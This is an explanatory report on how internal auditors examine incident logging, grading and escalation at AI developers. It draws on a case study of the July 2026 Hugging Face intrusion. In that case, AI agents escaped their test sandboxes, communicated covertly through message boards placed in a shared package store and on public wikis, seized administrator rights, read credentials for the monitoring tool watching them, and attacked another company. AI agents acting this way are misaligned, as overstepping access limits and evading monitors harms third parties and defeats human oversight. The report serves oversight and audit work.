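# Auditing incident management, near-miss reporting and escalation at AI developers

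## What an incident audit examines

An incident audit reviews how a company deals with things that go wrong. At an AI developer, the auditors check whether staff notice safety events, record them, judge how serious they are, tell the people who can act, and fix whatever made the events possible. One example of a safety event is a chatbot giving a user dangerous instructions. Another is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line) leaving its test environment and attacking another company, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The auditors assess whether the company would find out if a model were unsafe and what would happen next, while other specialists assess whether the model is safe.

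### Internal audit and the three lines

Internal audit is the natural choice for this work, though outside firms can also do it. An internal audit unit is part of the company but independent of the managers it examines, and it reports to the board on whether risk controls work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, sets its standards. In the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the main product is "assurance", a statement meant to raise people's confidence in how an organisation governs itself and controls risk, based on a comparison with established criteria.

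The three lines model shows where this unit sits. The IIA reissued the model on July 8, 2026, and its *Statements of Position* now address it mainly to boards. Mims (2026) summarises the roles for the accounting firm CRI in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. The first line is the managers and operating staff who own the risk from day to day. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which gives assurance and advice without taking management decisions.

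At an AI developer, the first line would be the researchers who train models and the engineers who run evaluations and monitoring. The second would be the risk and compliance staff who write the rules for grading incidents and press the engineers to follow them. If one safety team builds the monitors, reads the alerts and writes the grading rules, nobody in the second line is checking its work, and internal audit may be the first to review it independently.

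The head of internal audit, usually titled chief audit executive, reports to the board for the substance of the work and often to the chief executive for administration. Under the IIA standards, the board authorises this person's appointment and removal, and offers to meet them without senior management present. This matters for incidents because the executive whose team caused an event may also be the one who describes it to the board.

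"Internal audit" can also mean, more loosely, any audit that a company's own staff perform. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes this from the stricter sense. An audit in the looser sense might involve staff looking for ways to misuse an unreleased model and reporting their results to the research lead. This work may be useful, but it doesn't give the board an independent view.

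An audit also differs from an investigation. After a serious event, a company appoints investigators to find out why it happened, for example why an AI agent reached a particular server. Auditors examine whether the company's process for handling events caught this one properly and would catch the next. Investigators can spend months on a single case, while auditors need written criteria and usually many cases. An audit finding is a gap between the criteria and what the auditors see. If the policy gives engineers four hours to log an event and they took longer in six of twenty cases, that is a finding even if the delays caused no harm. Investigators use "root cause" to mean the reason the event was possible, while auditors use it to mean the reason for the gap, which in this example is whatever makes engineers log late.

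Internal auditors may help with an investigation, since the IIA counts forensic work among the advisory services they can offer, but they should not then audit their own work. When a chief audit executive temporarily takes on a job outside auditing, the IIA requires an independent third party to provide assurance over that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. The same reasoning applies to an audit team that has run an investigation. An event can also prompt an audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes unscheduled reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, and lists safety incidents among the reasons for them.

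### One event, from alert to closure

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the handling of one, caused harm or broke a safety or security boundary. For example, an AI agent taking a coding test in a sealed environment might find a working password that someone left there, log in to an internal company server and copy files. This would be an incident even if nobody was harmed, because the agent broke a security boundary. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because a later safeguard held. The same example would be a near miss if the password had expired the day before and the login had failed.

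The first trace of either event might be a monitoring alert at 02:10 about an odd login from a test machine. Until someone grades it, the alert is a warning signal, an observation that may point to an incident or near miss. If it does point to one, the event belongs in the incident register, the company's official list of incidents and near misses, with its grade, owner and status. The entry might be "agent used stray password; high; evaluations team; open". The capture rate is the share of events belonging in the register that staff actually enter. If 50 such events took place in a quarter and staff entered 20 of them, the capture rate is 40%.

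Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether they include near harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares those now in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, excludes it, as does the EU AI Act in its definition of a "serious incident". California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most capable models, also mostly requires actual harm. It makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A company's register has to cover more than these laws name, because otherwise the company would have no record of the expired password and could not ask who left it there.

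Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If 300 copies of the agent each try the password, the register could gain one entry or 300. The company has to settle this in writing before anyone can calculate a capture rate.

The table follows the version in which the password worked.

| Step | What happens | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The alert appears at 02:10. The engineer on duty reads it at 08:30. | Would anyone have noticed without the alert, and why did it sit unread for six hours? |
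| Logged | The engineer opens an entry in the register at 11:00. | Do all the events that belong in the register get there, and how soon? |
| Graded | The safety team grades it "high", because the agent crossed an access boundary. | Would a second person with the same facts and the same criteria choose the same grade? |
| Escalated | The duty manager calls the head of safety, who suspends the test. | Did someone with authority to stop the work hear in time to use it? |
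| Notified | Lawyers decide whether the company owes a report to an authority, and by when. | Did they pick the right duty and start the notification clock at the right moment? |
| Investigated | A team traces the password to a template that engineers use for every test environment. | Did the team reach the organisational causes, or stop at the first technical fault? |
| Fixed | Engineers clean the template and add an automatic scan for passwords. | Does the change work, and does it cover every environment with the same fault? |
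| Closed | The safety team closes the entry after the scan has run for a month. | What evidence did the person who closed it rely on? |

In a real incident, these steps may not happen in order. A manager may escalate before anyone has opened an entry, and a notification period can begin while staff still disagree about how to grade the incident. The auditor therefore tests each step separately and does not take an entry marked "closed" as proof that the earlier steps went well.

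The steps also call for two kinds of audit. Gomez and colleagues class monitoring, logging and incident response as system-level subjects, which auditors test by examining how they work in practice. They class escalation and board oversight as governance-level subjects, which auditors assess mostly through interviews and documents. Governance audits are cheaper and less disruptive, but they can miss what happens on the machines. Their example is Equifax, the credit bureau breached in 2017, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies on paper but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Similarly, an auditor who read only the escalation policy in the password case would not learn about the six hours.

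### The events nobody recorded

Most of the questions in the table start from an entry in the register. The hard question is how many events staff never recorded. Two developers might each show their auditors a register with 12 entries for the year. If 15 events took place at the first and 120 at the second, the share of events recorded, or capture rate, is 80% at the first and 10% at the second. The auditors could examine every entry and find sensible grades, prompt escalation and fixes that work at both companies, so they could not tell from the entries which company had missed most of its events.

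If N is the number of events that should be in the register and c is the capture rate, the register has R = c × N entries. The auditor can count R but knows neither c nor N, so a short register could result from a few well-reported events or many badly reported ones. Sampling more entries from the register does not help, because the missing events are not in it.

Trends mislead in the same way. If the second company has only 60 events next year and staff record half of them, the register grows from 12 entries to 30. A chart for the board would then show incidents up by 150%, even though the number of events halved. If the board reacts by demanding fewer incidents, staff will probably report fewer of them.

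An auditor who can estimate a capture rate should estimate it separately for serious events wherever the numbers allow, because the overall rate doesn't show how many serious events were missed. If 10 of the second company's original 120 events were serious, its 12 entries might include nine of them or only two. The overall rate is 10% either way, but the company missed one serious event in the first case and eight in the second.

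Some events are never reported as incidents because an engineer repairs the fault and moves on, or files it as an ordinary software bug. Others go unreported because staff feel torn between their values and their loyalty, or fear retaliation, as Schuett notes of misconduct in general. Other events never reach the developer's staff. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident can be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications built on the model.

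Better monitoring would close only part of the gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company that relied only on monitors might have missed more than a third of these incidents or learned of them later. The figure covers production incidents in general, so it may not apply to safety events, and it excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors reported.

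Underreporting is the main difficulty in an incident audit. An auditor can detect a late escalation by comparing dates, but an unlogged event has no grade to check and no owner, and quite possibly nobody has asked whether the company had to notify an authority. Financial auditors test whether recorded purchases are real by looking for the goods, but to find missing entries they start with the goods in the warehouse and look for them in the ledger. Similarly, an incident auditor needs to start from records that people or machines made for other purposes and check whether the incidents in them were logged. A short register doesn't prove concealment, and an auditor who starts by assuming concealment will get little help from the engineers.

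AI incident audits can borrow methods from older fields. Aviation has the safety management system, a required set of processes for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking the controls and promoting safety, along with a way to rate how well those processes work. Hospitals use triggers, which are clues in routine records that mark them for closer review because harm may have occurred. For example, an order for an antidote can lead a reviewer to an unreported overdose. IT service management, the discipline of keeping computer services running, uses tickets with timestamps, a severity level and a named owner. According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk fields build the search for near misses into their detection systems, and AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Borrowing these methods will not be straightforward, because hospital reviewers know fairly well what harm looks like in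 a patient's chart, but nobody has comparable experience with the logs of AI agents.

### Schuett's argument, and which developers have internal audit

The proposal that AI developers should have internal audit goes back largely to Schuett's 2023 paper on companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett argues that the board is responsible for overseeing risk, but many of its members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, and executives have their own interests. For example, a head of research whose career would gain from releasing a model may play down its dangers. Internal audit gives the board a second source, because the chief audit executive reports how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are. Outside auditors can do some of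 this, but they usually have less access and see the company at only one point in time.

He adds that auditors may find flaws in risk management before someone gets hurt, that the company looks more responsible to outsiders, and that worried staff gain a contact who does not answer to their managers. One method he lists can directly test for underreporting. The auditor asks an engineer to break a policy and sees whether anyone catches it. The auditor then knows for certain that an event took place, which the register cannot show.

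Schuett acknowledges that internal audit costs money, slows decisions, depends heavily on the people who do it and can create a false sense of security. The most damaging objection is the lack of evidence. Studies in other industries link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger internal controls and less fraud, but he concedes that these are not the benefits he claims for AI developers and that the results might not transfer. He also cites a survey, of which he was the lead author, in which 86% of 51 experts agreed that such companies should have an internal audit team. The survey is evidence of support among those experts, not of whether internal audit works. His argument is still plausible because it rests on incentives of executives and boards that are familiar from other companies. A revised version of the paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*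 (Schuett, 2024), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

There is little public information about which AI developers have an internal audit team. In May 2023, Schuett concluded from proxy statements, which publicly traded US companies file with the securities regulator, that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta seemed to have one. Based on public information, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not seem to. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so Alphabet's auditors could in principle examine it, but that does not mean they look at model safety. These observations do not establish which developers have internal audit teams in late 2026.

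Gomez and colleagues, writing in December 2025, found that developers were commissioning outside tests of particular model capabilities and obtaining security certificates. They found little evidence of assurance over company-wide governance, organisational controls or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks, all of which incident handling depends on. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many leading developers have signed, now creates some pressure for this kind of assurance. Signatories must assign and document responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The Code lets signatories decide how to organise this, so a developer could comply by hiring an outside firm.

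To find out whether a particular company currently audits its incident handling, one can check whether it has a chief audit executive who reports to the board, and then whether that person's audit plan covers it. A company can easily have such an executive without auditing incident handling, since its internal audit unit may check only revenue and payments.

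## The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face until July 20, 2026, a week after the intrusion ended. By then its staff had seen signs of the same behaviour in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. The case is useful to auditors because staff noticed the problem early, so part of the failure was in how OpenAI handled their observations.

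Most of what outsiders know comes from two documents that OpenAI published on August 26, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). In both, OpenAI is describing its own failure, and it names none of the staff involved.

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that OpenAI had largely cut off from the internet. They could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally and many separate runs shared. Some agents were in training, and others were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability.

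### Late May: an internal team sees the message board

On May 12, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed for its task. It left a note in the Artifactory store asking other agents for the file, and this became the first post on an improvised message board. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the store, so they could do this without exploiting a security flaw. By May 26, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

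At about that time, OpenAI writes, "an internal team observed an agent engage in message board activity" and saw cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say what the team decided or whether it told anyone. The activity continued, and nearly six weeks later the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the board existed.

The team may have seen only one agent leaving notes, which could have seemed odd but harmless. The internet access is harder to excuse because it breached a security boundary, which made it an incident whether or not anyone understood the message board.

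Acting in late May might also have done more good than acting later. Training of a new "highly persistent" model began on June 11, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which is based on a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. OpenAI describes the model that drove the intrusion in similar words, and says that it trained while the board and the unintended internet access existed. If this is the same model, staff had about 16 days to remove the board before its training began. The match is uncertain because Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), an article on the same talk, says that testing of a model involved in the intrusion began on May 7.

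### June 27: the on-call staff let the run continue

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, which meant that something in the research network was checking for open connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move through the network. At least some of OpenAI's incident responders therefore knew about the message board by June 27. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

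OpenAI does not explain this advice. A plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so signs of hacking during the test can look normal. That might justify some patience with a port sweep, but not ignoring the message board, because OpenAI intended agents on separate tasks to work alone.

The responders also seem to have missed that the agents had gained administrator access the evening before, because OpenAI mentions evidence of that access only in connection with July 5. On June 29, two days after the advice, agents began running their own commands through Artifactory.

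OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run, whether they passed the matter to anyone senior, or whether they knew what the other team had seen in May. Anyone who connected the two observations would have known that agents had been communicating this way for at least a month, which would have made the June alert look much less like a side effect of one test.

### July 4 to 7: the outage, the repair and the restart

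Late on July 4, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. On July 5, responders opened a security incident. This time they found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had taken administrator-level control. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 they had blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights and had told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

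This response was much stronger than the one in June, but it focused on repairing a piece of software. According to OpenAI, the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time. Perhaps nobody told the leaders about the board, or perhaps they heard something about notes between agents and did not see why the notes mattered. A better reporting route would help with the first failure, while the second calls for people who understand agent behaviour to take part in the company's decisions.

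OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart. If those leaders did, they did so without knowing that agents had been sharing discoveries for eight weeks. The repair held for less than two days. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, and by 16:01 that day they had a new message board.

### July 11 to 21: the intrusion and its discovery

Agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on July 11. By July 13 they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice at the time. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. By then, some OpenAI staff had seen the company's agents reach the internet without permission, but OpenAI has not indicated that anyone connected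 this with Hugging Face's disclosure.

An alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 about unusual activity with Artifactory credentials led to the discovery. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face. The discovery was therefore partly luck, since OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the Hugging Face compromise without this second attack.

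Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in, and had come across OpenAI's Artifactory address in its investigation. OpenAI then concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. It publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21.

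### How long the warnings went unused

The table counts calendar days between the dates OpenAI gives.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Late-May observation (taken as May 26) | June 27 alert | 32 |
| Late-May observation (taken as May 26) | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face, July 20 | 55 |
| June 27 alert | Security incident opened, July 5 | 8 |
| June 27 alert | First code execution at Hugging Face, July 11 | 14 |
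| June 27 alert | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face, July 20 | 23 |
| First code execution at Hugging Face, July 11 | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face, July 20 | 9 |

The 55-day figure is approximate because OpenAI dates the observation only to "around the same time" as May 26 and to "late May". If the team saw the activity on May 31, the delay was 50 days.

The 14 days between the alert and the first code execution are the most useful figure for judging whether the June decision mattered, because OpenAI could still have protected Hugging Face during that time. The company did shut Artifactory down for repair on July 5, but the agents found a way round the repair. Stopping the run on June 27 and restarting it after a similar repair might only have delayed the intrusion. Preventing it would probably have required someone to recognise that the agents were working together and to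 keep the evaluations stopped until the agents could no longer do so.

### Where OpenAI's accounts differ

OpenAI's accounts agree in outline but differ on some dates and details. A table at the end of the technical report dates the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory to April 20. The report's main text begins with May 8, when an agent wrote a file there by accident, and the blog post's timeline begins with the note of May 12. All three dates can be right if April 20 marks the first file of any kind, May 8 the first file OpenAI thought worth describing, and May 12 the first message.

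The date of the rebuild is harder to reconcile. According to the table, the rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, but OpenAI's blog post lists the rebuild under July 8. Time zones do not explain the gap, because 01:16 UTC on July 6 was still July 5 in San Francisco. The blog entry may only mean that the work was complete by July 8. But evaluations resumed on July 7, so the correct date determines whether OpenAI restarted them before or after the rebuild.

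The report also gives two accounts of how the July 5 incident was detected. According to the main text, monitoring systems triggered an alert, but according to the table, responders noticed unusual activity while restoring Artifactory after it crashed. An auditor testing the monitors needs to know which is right, because in the second account the crash, rather than an alert, led responders to the agents.

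OpenAI's accounts also differ on how the message board's messages came to be deleted. Axios and Willison both report that OpenAI said at Black Hat that it had cleared them after the outage, but its blog post calls this a side effect of rebuilding Artifactory. If somebody deleted the messages on purpose, at least one person working on the July incident knew about the board, even if the leaders did not.

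The table omits both the late-May observation and the June 27 alert, and the blog post omits the alert. The table's omissions may be innocent, since OpenAI presents it as a list of technical events. Still, a director who read only the table would conclude that staff first noticed something on July 5.

An auditor should settle such differences from the original records, such as server logs, incident tickets and messages among the on-call staff, rather than by choosing the most detailed or latest document. Every event should go on one timeline, with a written definition of what counts as its start. Until the records confirm a date, the auditor should report both versions and say whether the choice changes a finding. The April 20 date changes none of the delays above, because nothing suggests that anyone noticed the file at the time, but the rebuild date could change the finding on the restart.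 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, so the records should still exist.

### What OpenAI admitted, and what came out later

"With the benefit of hindsight," OpenAI writes in the technical report, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." In the blog post of the same day, OpenAI says that they "should" have, which is a clearer admission because it concedes that the response fell short of the company's own expectations. OpenAI also says there that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. It does not claim in either document that an earlier response would have stopped the intrusion, although a Next Web headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented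 the Hugging Face breach*, suggests it.

OpenAI announced new escalation rules but said it was still reviewing how it responds to this kind of event in training and testing, including the practices that shaped detection and response before the intrusion. That review would have to explain the silence after the late-May observation and the advice of June 27. The outside investigators could not cover those earlier events because OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

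On September 4, researchers disclosed that other OpenAI agents had been using public wikis as message boards since May. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) notes that activity on one wiki stopped on June 22. Willison guesses that OpenAI shut the agents down. If he is right, some staff had another warning five days before the June 27 alert. He also quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki activity for weeks before it became public, and that people who wanted a wider investigation met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

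California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a court case that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision (reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). An auditor can use these allegations to decide what to investigate, but can't treat them as findings.

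The most important later report concerns warnings to top executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times article of September 29 about two employees who had emailed the executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw messages from the employees raising these concerns, but the claim that no extra security measures followed comes only from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

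These emails were about monitoring in general, not the message board, so they don't contradict OpenAI's statement that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the board. They do weaken the idea that the whole problem was information failing to reach people with the authority to act. If the account is accurate, one warning did reach such people, and they decided that the release schedule mattered more.

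## Planning the audit: access, independence and legal privilege

Auditors choose which period, teams and computer systems to examine before they test anything, and a poor choice can exclude the most important events. For example, an audit of OpenAI's incident handling from July 1 to September 30, 2026 would have left out both the late-May observation and the June 27 alert. An audit of the previous three months would have covered both, but the auditors might not have seen why they mattered, because the intrusion came later.

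### Choosing what to cover

The audit could reasonably cover the past 12 months, with auditors free to follow any event back to its first sign and forward to its last fix. For the Hugging Face intrusion, they would go back to April, when agents first wrote a file to the Artifactory store. That is a much longer period than the seven days OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research.

AI developers run models in training, in evaluations, in their staff's daily work, in products and at contractors such as outside testers. At OpenAI, an audit that looked only at products would have missed the intrusion and the warnings in the company's own network, because the agents were in training runs and a cybersecurity test. An auditor from ordinary software companies might make this mistake by starting with the products, since customers use them. Research environments can also have weaker safeguards than products,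 as ExploitGym did. Gomez and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside assurance still mostly ignored the risks of using models internally before release.

A plan that lists environments team by team can miss the services that teams share. Artifactory, a package store, served many separate runs, so auditors who examined one evaluation at a time might have treated it as another team's responsibility. The plan should therefore list shared services, such as package stores and cloud accounts, and name an owner for each. Auditors can see a contractor's logs only if the contract allows it. If it doesn't, they should report this as a limit on the audit.

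The plan also has to divide the auditors' time. In an example plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 80 days for an audit of incident response. If the team spends 60 of those days checking entries in the incident register, it has 20 left to look for events that nobody entered.

### Records, and how long they last

Auditors should collect records from the systems that produced them, because a summary from the audited team contains only what the team noticed and chose to include.

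| Record | What it can establish | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alerts, including dismissed ones | When a monitor first flagged the event | Automatic deletion, or a change of monitoring tool |
| Tickets and on-call notes | Who took the event on and what they decided | Staff edit, merge or delete tickets |
| Chat and email | What staff thought the event meant and whom they told | Short retention settings, or closed accounts of former staff |
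| Agent logs, including commands and reasoning | What the agent did, and in what order | Engineers delete bulky logs after a run |
| Server and network logs | Whether the agent logs are complete | A rebuilt server, or an agent with administrator rights |
| Postmortems (staff reviews written after an event) | Which causes staff found and which fixes they promised | New versions replace candid drafts |
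| Board and committee papers | What directors heard, and when | Lawyers restrict access |

Each company sets its own retention periods, and a system's actual setting may differ from the written policy, so the auditor should record the actual setting for every system on the list. If the company keeps alerts for only 90 days, an auditor who collects them on October 1 finds nothing from before July 3, and the alerts for about three-quarters of a 12-month audit period are missing. If the auditor collects alerts two months after the audit period ends, the company would have to keep them for 14 months to cover the whole period.

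Short log retention does the most damage when staff take a long time to understand what they saw. If OpenAI had kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, the logs from May 26 would have been gone by June 25, two days before the port-sweep alert. Nobody could then have checked whether the two observations had the same cause.

Gomez and colleagues give an example of an audit finding on this problem, in which a company deleted important data under its standard retention rules before anyone investigated. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. This would help with events that somebody noticed, but an auditor would look for unreported events in the unflagged sessions, which would stay on the old schedule. A company that can't afford to store every full log could keep the commands, network connections and times from all runs and delete the rest sooner.

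The auditors should ask administrators to suspend deletion of records before announcing the scope to the teams concerned. They can then copy the records to storage that neither those teams nor any AI agent can change, and note who handled each copy. Separate storage matters because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. The auditors should also compute a hash of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the contents.

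Copying so much sensitive material creates a security risk of its own. Gomez and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which general auditors read policies on ordinary company systems and technical specialists examine logs in a "clean room", an environment with no outside connection and no way to export data. They also suggest limiting how long auditors have access and how many queries they can run. Query limits suit an auditor inspecting a few known cases, but they could prevent a search through thousands of runs for unreported events. The company could instead let auditors run that search freely inside the clean room and control what they take out.

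### Who should do the work

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm for the whole job, or "co-source" by keeping an internal audit unit and bringing in specialists. The table shows how Gomez and colleagues compare these options.

| | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the systems and staff, but may be new to auditing | Combines inside knowledge with outside specialists | Experienced in auditing, but knows the company less well |
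| Independence | Can be sound, but outsiders may doubt it | Outside participation adds credibility | Looks independent, unless the firm also sells the company other services |
| Confidentiality | Lowest risk | Company can reserve the most sensitive records for its own auditors | Highest risk, or auditors see less |
| Cost | High fixed cost and slow to set up | Smaller fixed cost, with specialists as needed | Quick to set up, but can be expensive |

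They favour a chief audit executive inside the company who can call on outside specialists. Their ratings are judgements, since nobody has compared the results of the three arrangements at AI developers. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

Co-sourcing seems right for incident audits too, because the work needs people who know whom to ask and people who can read agent logs. But it can fail if the company withholds the logs from the specialists it hired. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, in which METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions. This method protects secrets, but it would be a weak way to find unreported incidents, because a company can't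 answer questions about events it doesn't know happened.

Staff who move into internal audit from a safety team bring useful knowledge, but they should not audit controls they recently helped to build. The audit plan should record each auditor's previous work, including any role in responding to the incidents under review.

### What the professional standards require

The *Global Internal Audit Standards*, in force since January 2025, apply equally to employees and outside contractors who provide internal audit services, according to the IIA. Hiring a firm therefore does not release the company from them. If auditors cannot follow a requirement, the chief audit executive must document why and what the auditors did instead.

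The most useful requirement for planning is that internal auditors have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. Senior managers should help secure this access, according to a summary of the standards by Medway Council, an English local authority. Gomez and colleagues explain that auditors with too little access can give only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the "reasonable assurance" an audit normally aims for. For example, an auditor who saw the incident register but no logs might reasonably conclude that staff handled the recorded incidents well, but not that the register was complete.

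The IIA also issues "topical requirements", which auditors must follow whenever an audit covers the topic. Its *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* (2025) took effect on February 5, 2026. A summary from the IIA (2025) lists rules for escalating risks above the company's tolerance and a tested plan for detecting, containing, recovering from and learning from incidents. An auditor can apply these criteria to the agents' takeover of Artifactory, which was an attack on OpenAI's own systems.

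Cybersecurity criteria fit other AI incidents less well. The Institute of Internal Auditors describes cybersecurity as protecting an organisation's own information assets, so a company could meet the cybersecurity requirement and still have no process for noticing that its agents were attacking someone else. The requirement also would not cover a chatbot that gives a user dangerous instructions. For these events, the auditor needs criteria from the company's safety policy. Two further topical requirements listed by the accounting firm Rehmann may help. One covers third-party risk, which is relevant to contractors, and takes effect on September 15, 2026. The other covers organisational behaviour and takes effect on December 15.

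### When lawyers lead the investigation

After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often take charge because they expect lawsuits or questions from regulators. They hire the technical investigators, who report to them, so that the company can claim legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers confidential. To protect that claim, the lawyers may limit who sees the report and ask staff not to discuss the event in writing. The auditor may then find that the root-cause analysis is missing from the incident's register entry, and engineers may have to fix the fault without reading the full explanation.

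In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. An on-call engineer's message of June 27 would not become privileged just because a lawyer later read it. But if the engineer wrote nothing at the time and explained the decision only to a lawyer, the lawyer's notes might be the only record of the explanation. The auditor could still ask the engineer, but perhaps months later, when the engineer remembers less.

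Privilege can also fail to protect the company. In 2020, a US federal court ordered Capital One, a bank, to give a security firm's report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing it. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons anyway.

The best time to settle the auditors' access is before an incident, in the audit charter, the document in which the board sets out internal audit's authority. The model charter that IIA Switzerland provides leaves out requirements specific to an industry or jurisdiction, so an AI developer would have to add its own terms on privilege. These could include the following:

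- Engineers write a factual timeline of every serious incident as an ordinary business record, whoever leads the investigation.
- Lawyers may withhold legal advice from the auditors, but not original logs, tickets and messages, and they may not stop auditors interviewing staff.
- When lawyers claim privilege over an investigation, they tell the chief audit executive which event it concerns and which documents they are withholding.
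- A board committee, rather than the company's top lawyer, settles disputes over access within a fixed time.

A frank timeline can help people who sue the company, so lawyers may object to it. But without one the company's own engineers may not learn what went wrong, and the underlying logs are not privileged anyway. Lawyers have a stronger reason to keep privileged reports from outside auditors, because showing them to an outsider can end the privilege. The risk is usually smaller with internal auditors, because they are part of the company.

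An audit can also cover the lawyers' own role. For example, OpenAI disputes a claim that its legal advisers resisted a wider investigation of the agents' wiki activity. An auditor who needed the legal team's permission to see records could not test that claim.

### What outside auditors could verify

Outside auditors are more credible than internal ones because the company does not employ them, but how much they can learn about incidents depends on their access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits by independent third parties.

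At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one AI system and take the company's statements largely at face value. They could confirm that an incident policy exists, but not that staff follow it. At AAL-2, they receive information on past incidents, read escalation logs and interview staff across several departments. They could find that managers heard about a known incident too late. They would still assume that the areas they sampled were typical and that the company was not deceiving them. If the company supplies the list of past incidents, an AAL-2 audit could miss the same unreported events that are missing from the register.

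AAL-3 auditors could look for those events much more effectively, because they would have continuous access to internal messages about safety and security and could examine any system. If the team that saw the message board in late May had written to anyone about it, the auditors might have found that message. At AAL-4, several audit teams would also make surprise inspections and pay whistleblowers for certain disclosures, such as revealing hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues write that neither level is feasible yet. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and estimate, with very high uncertainty, that it might cost $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1.

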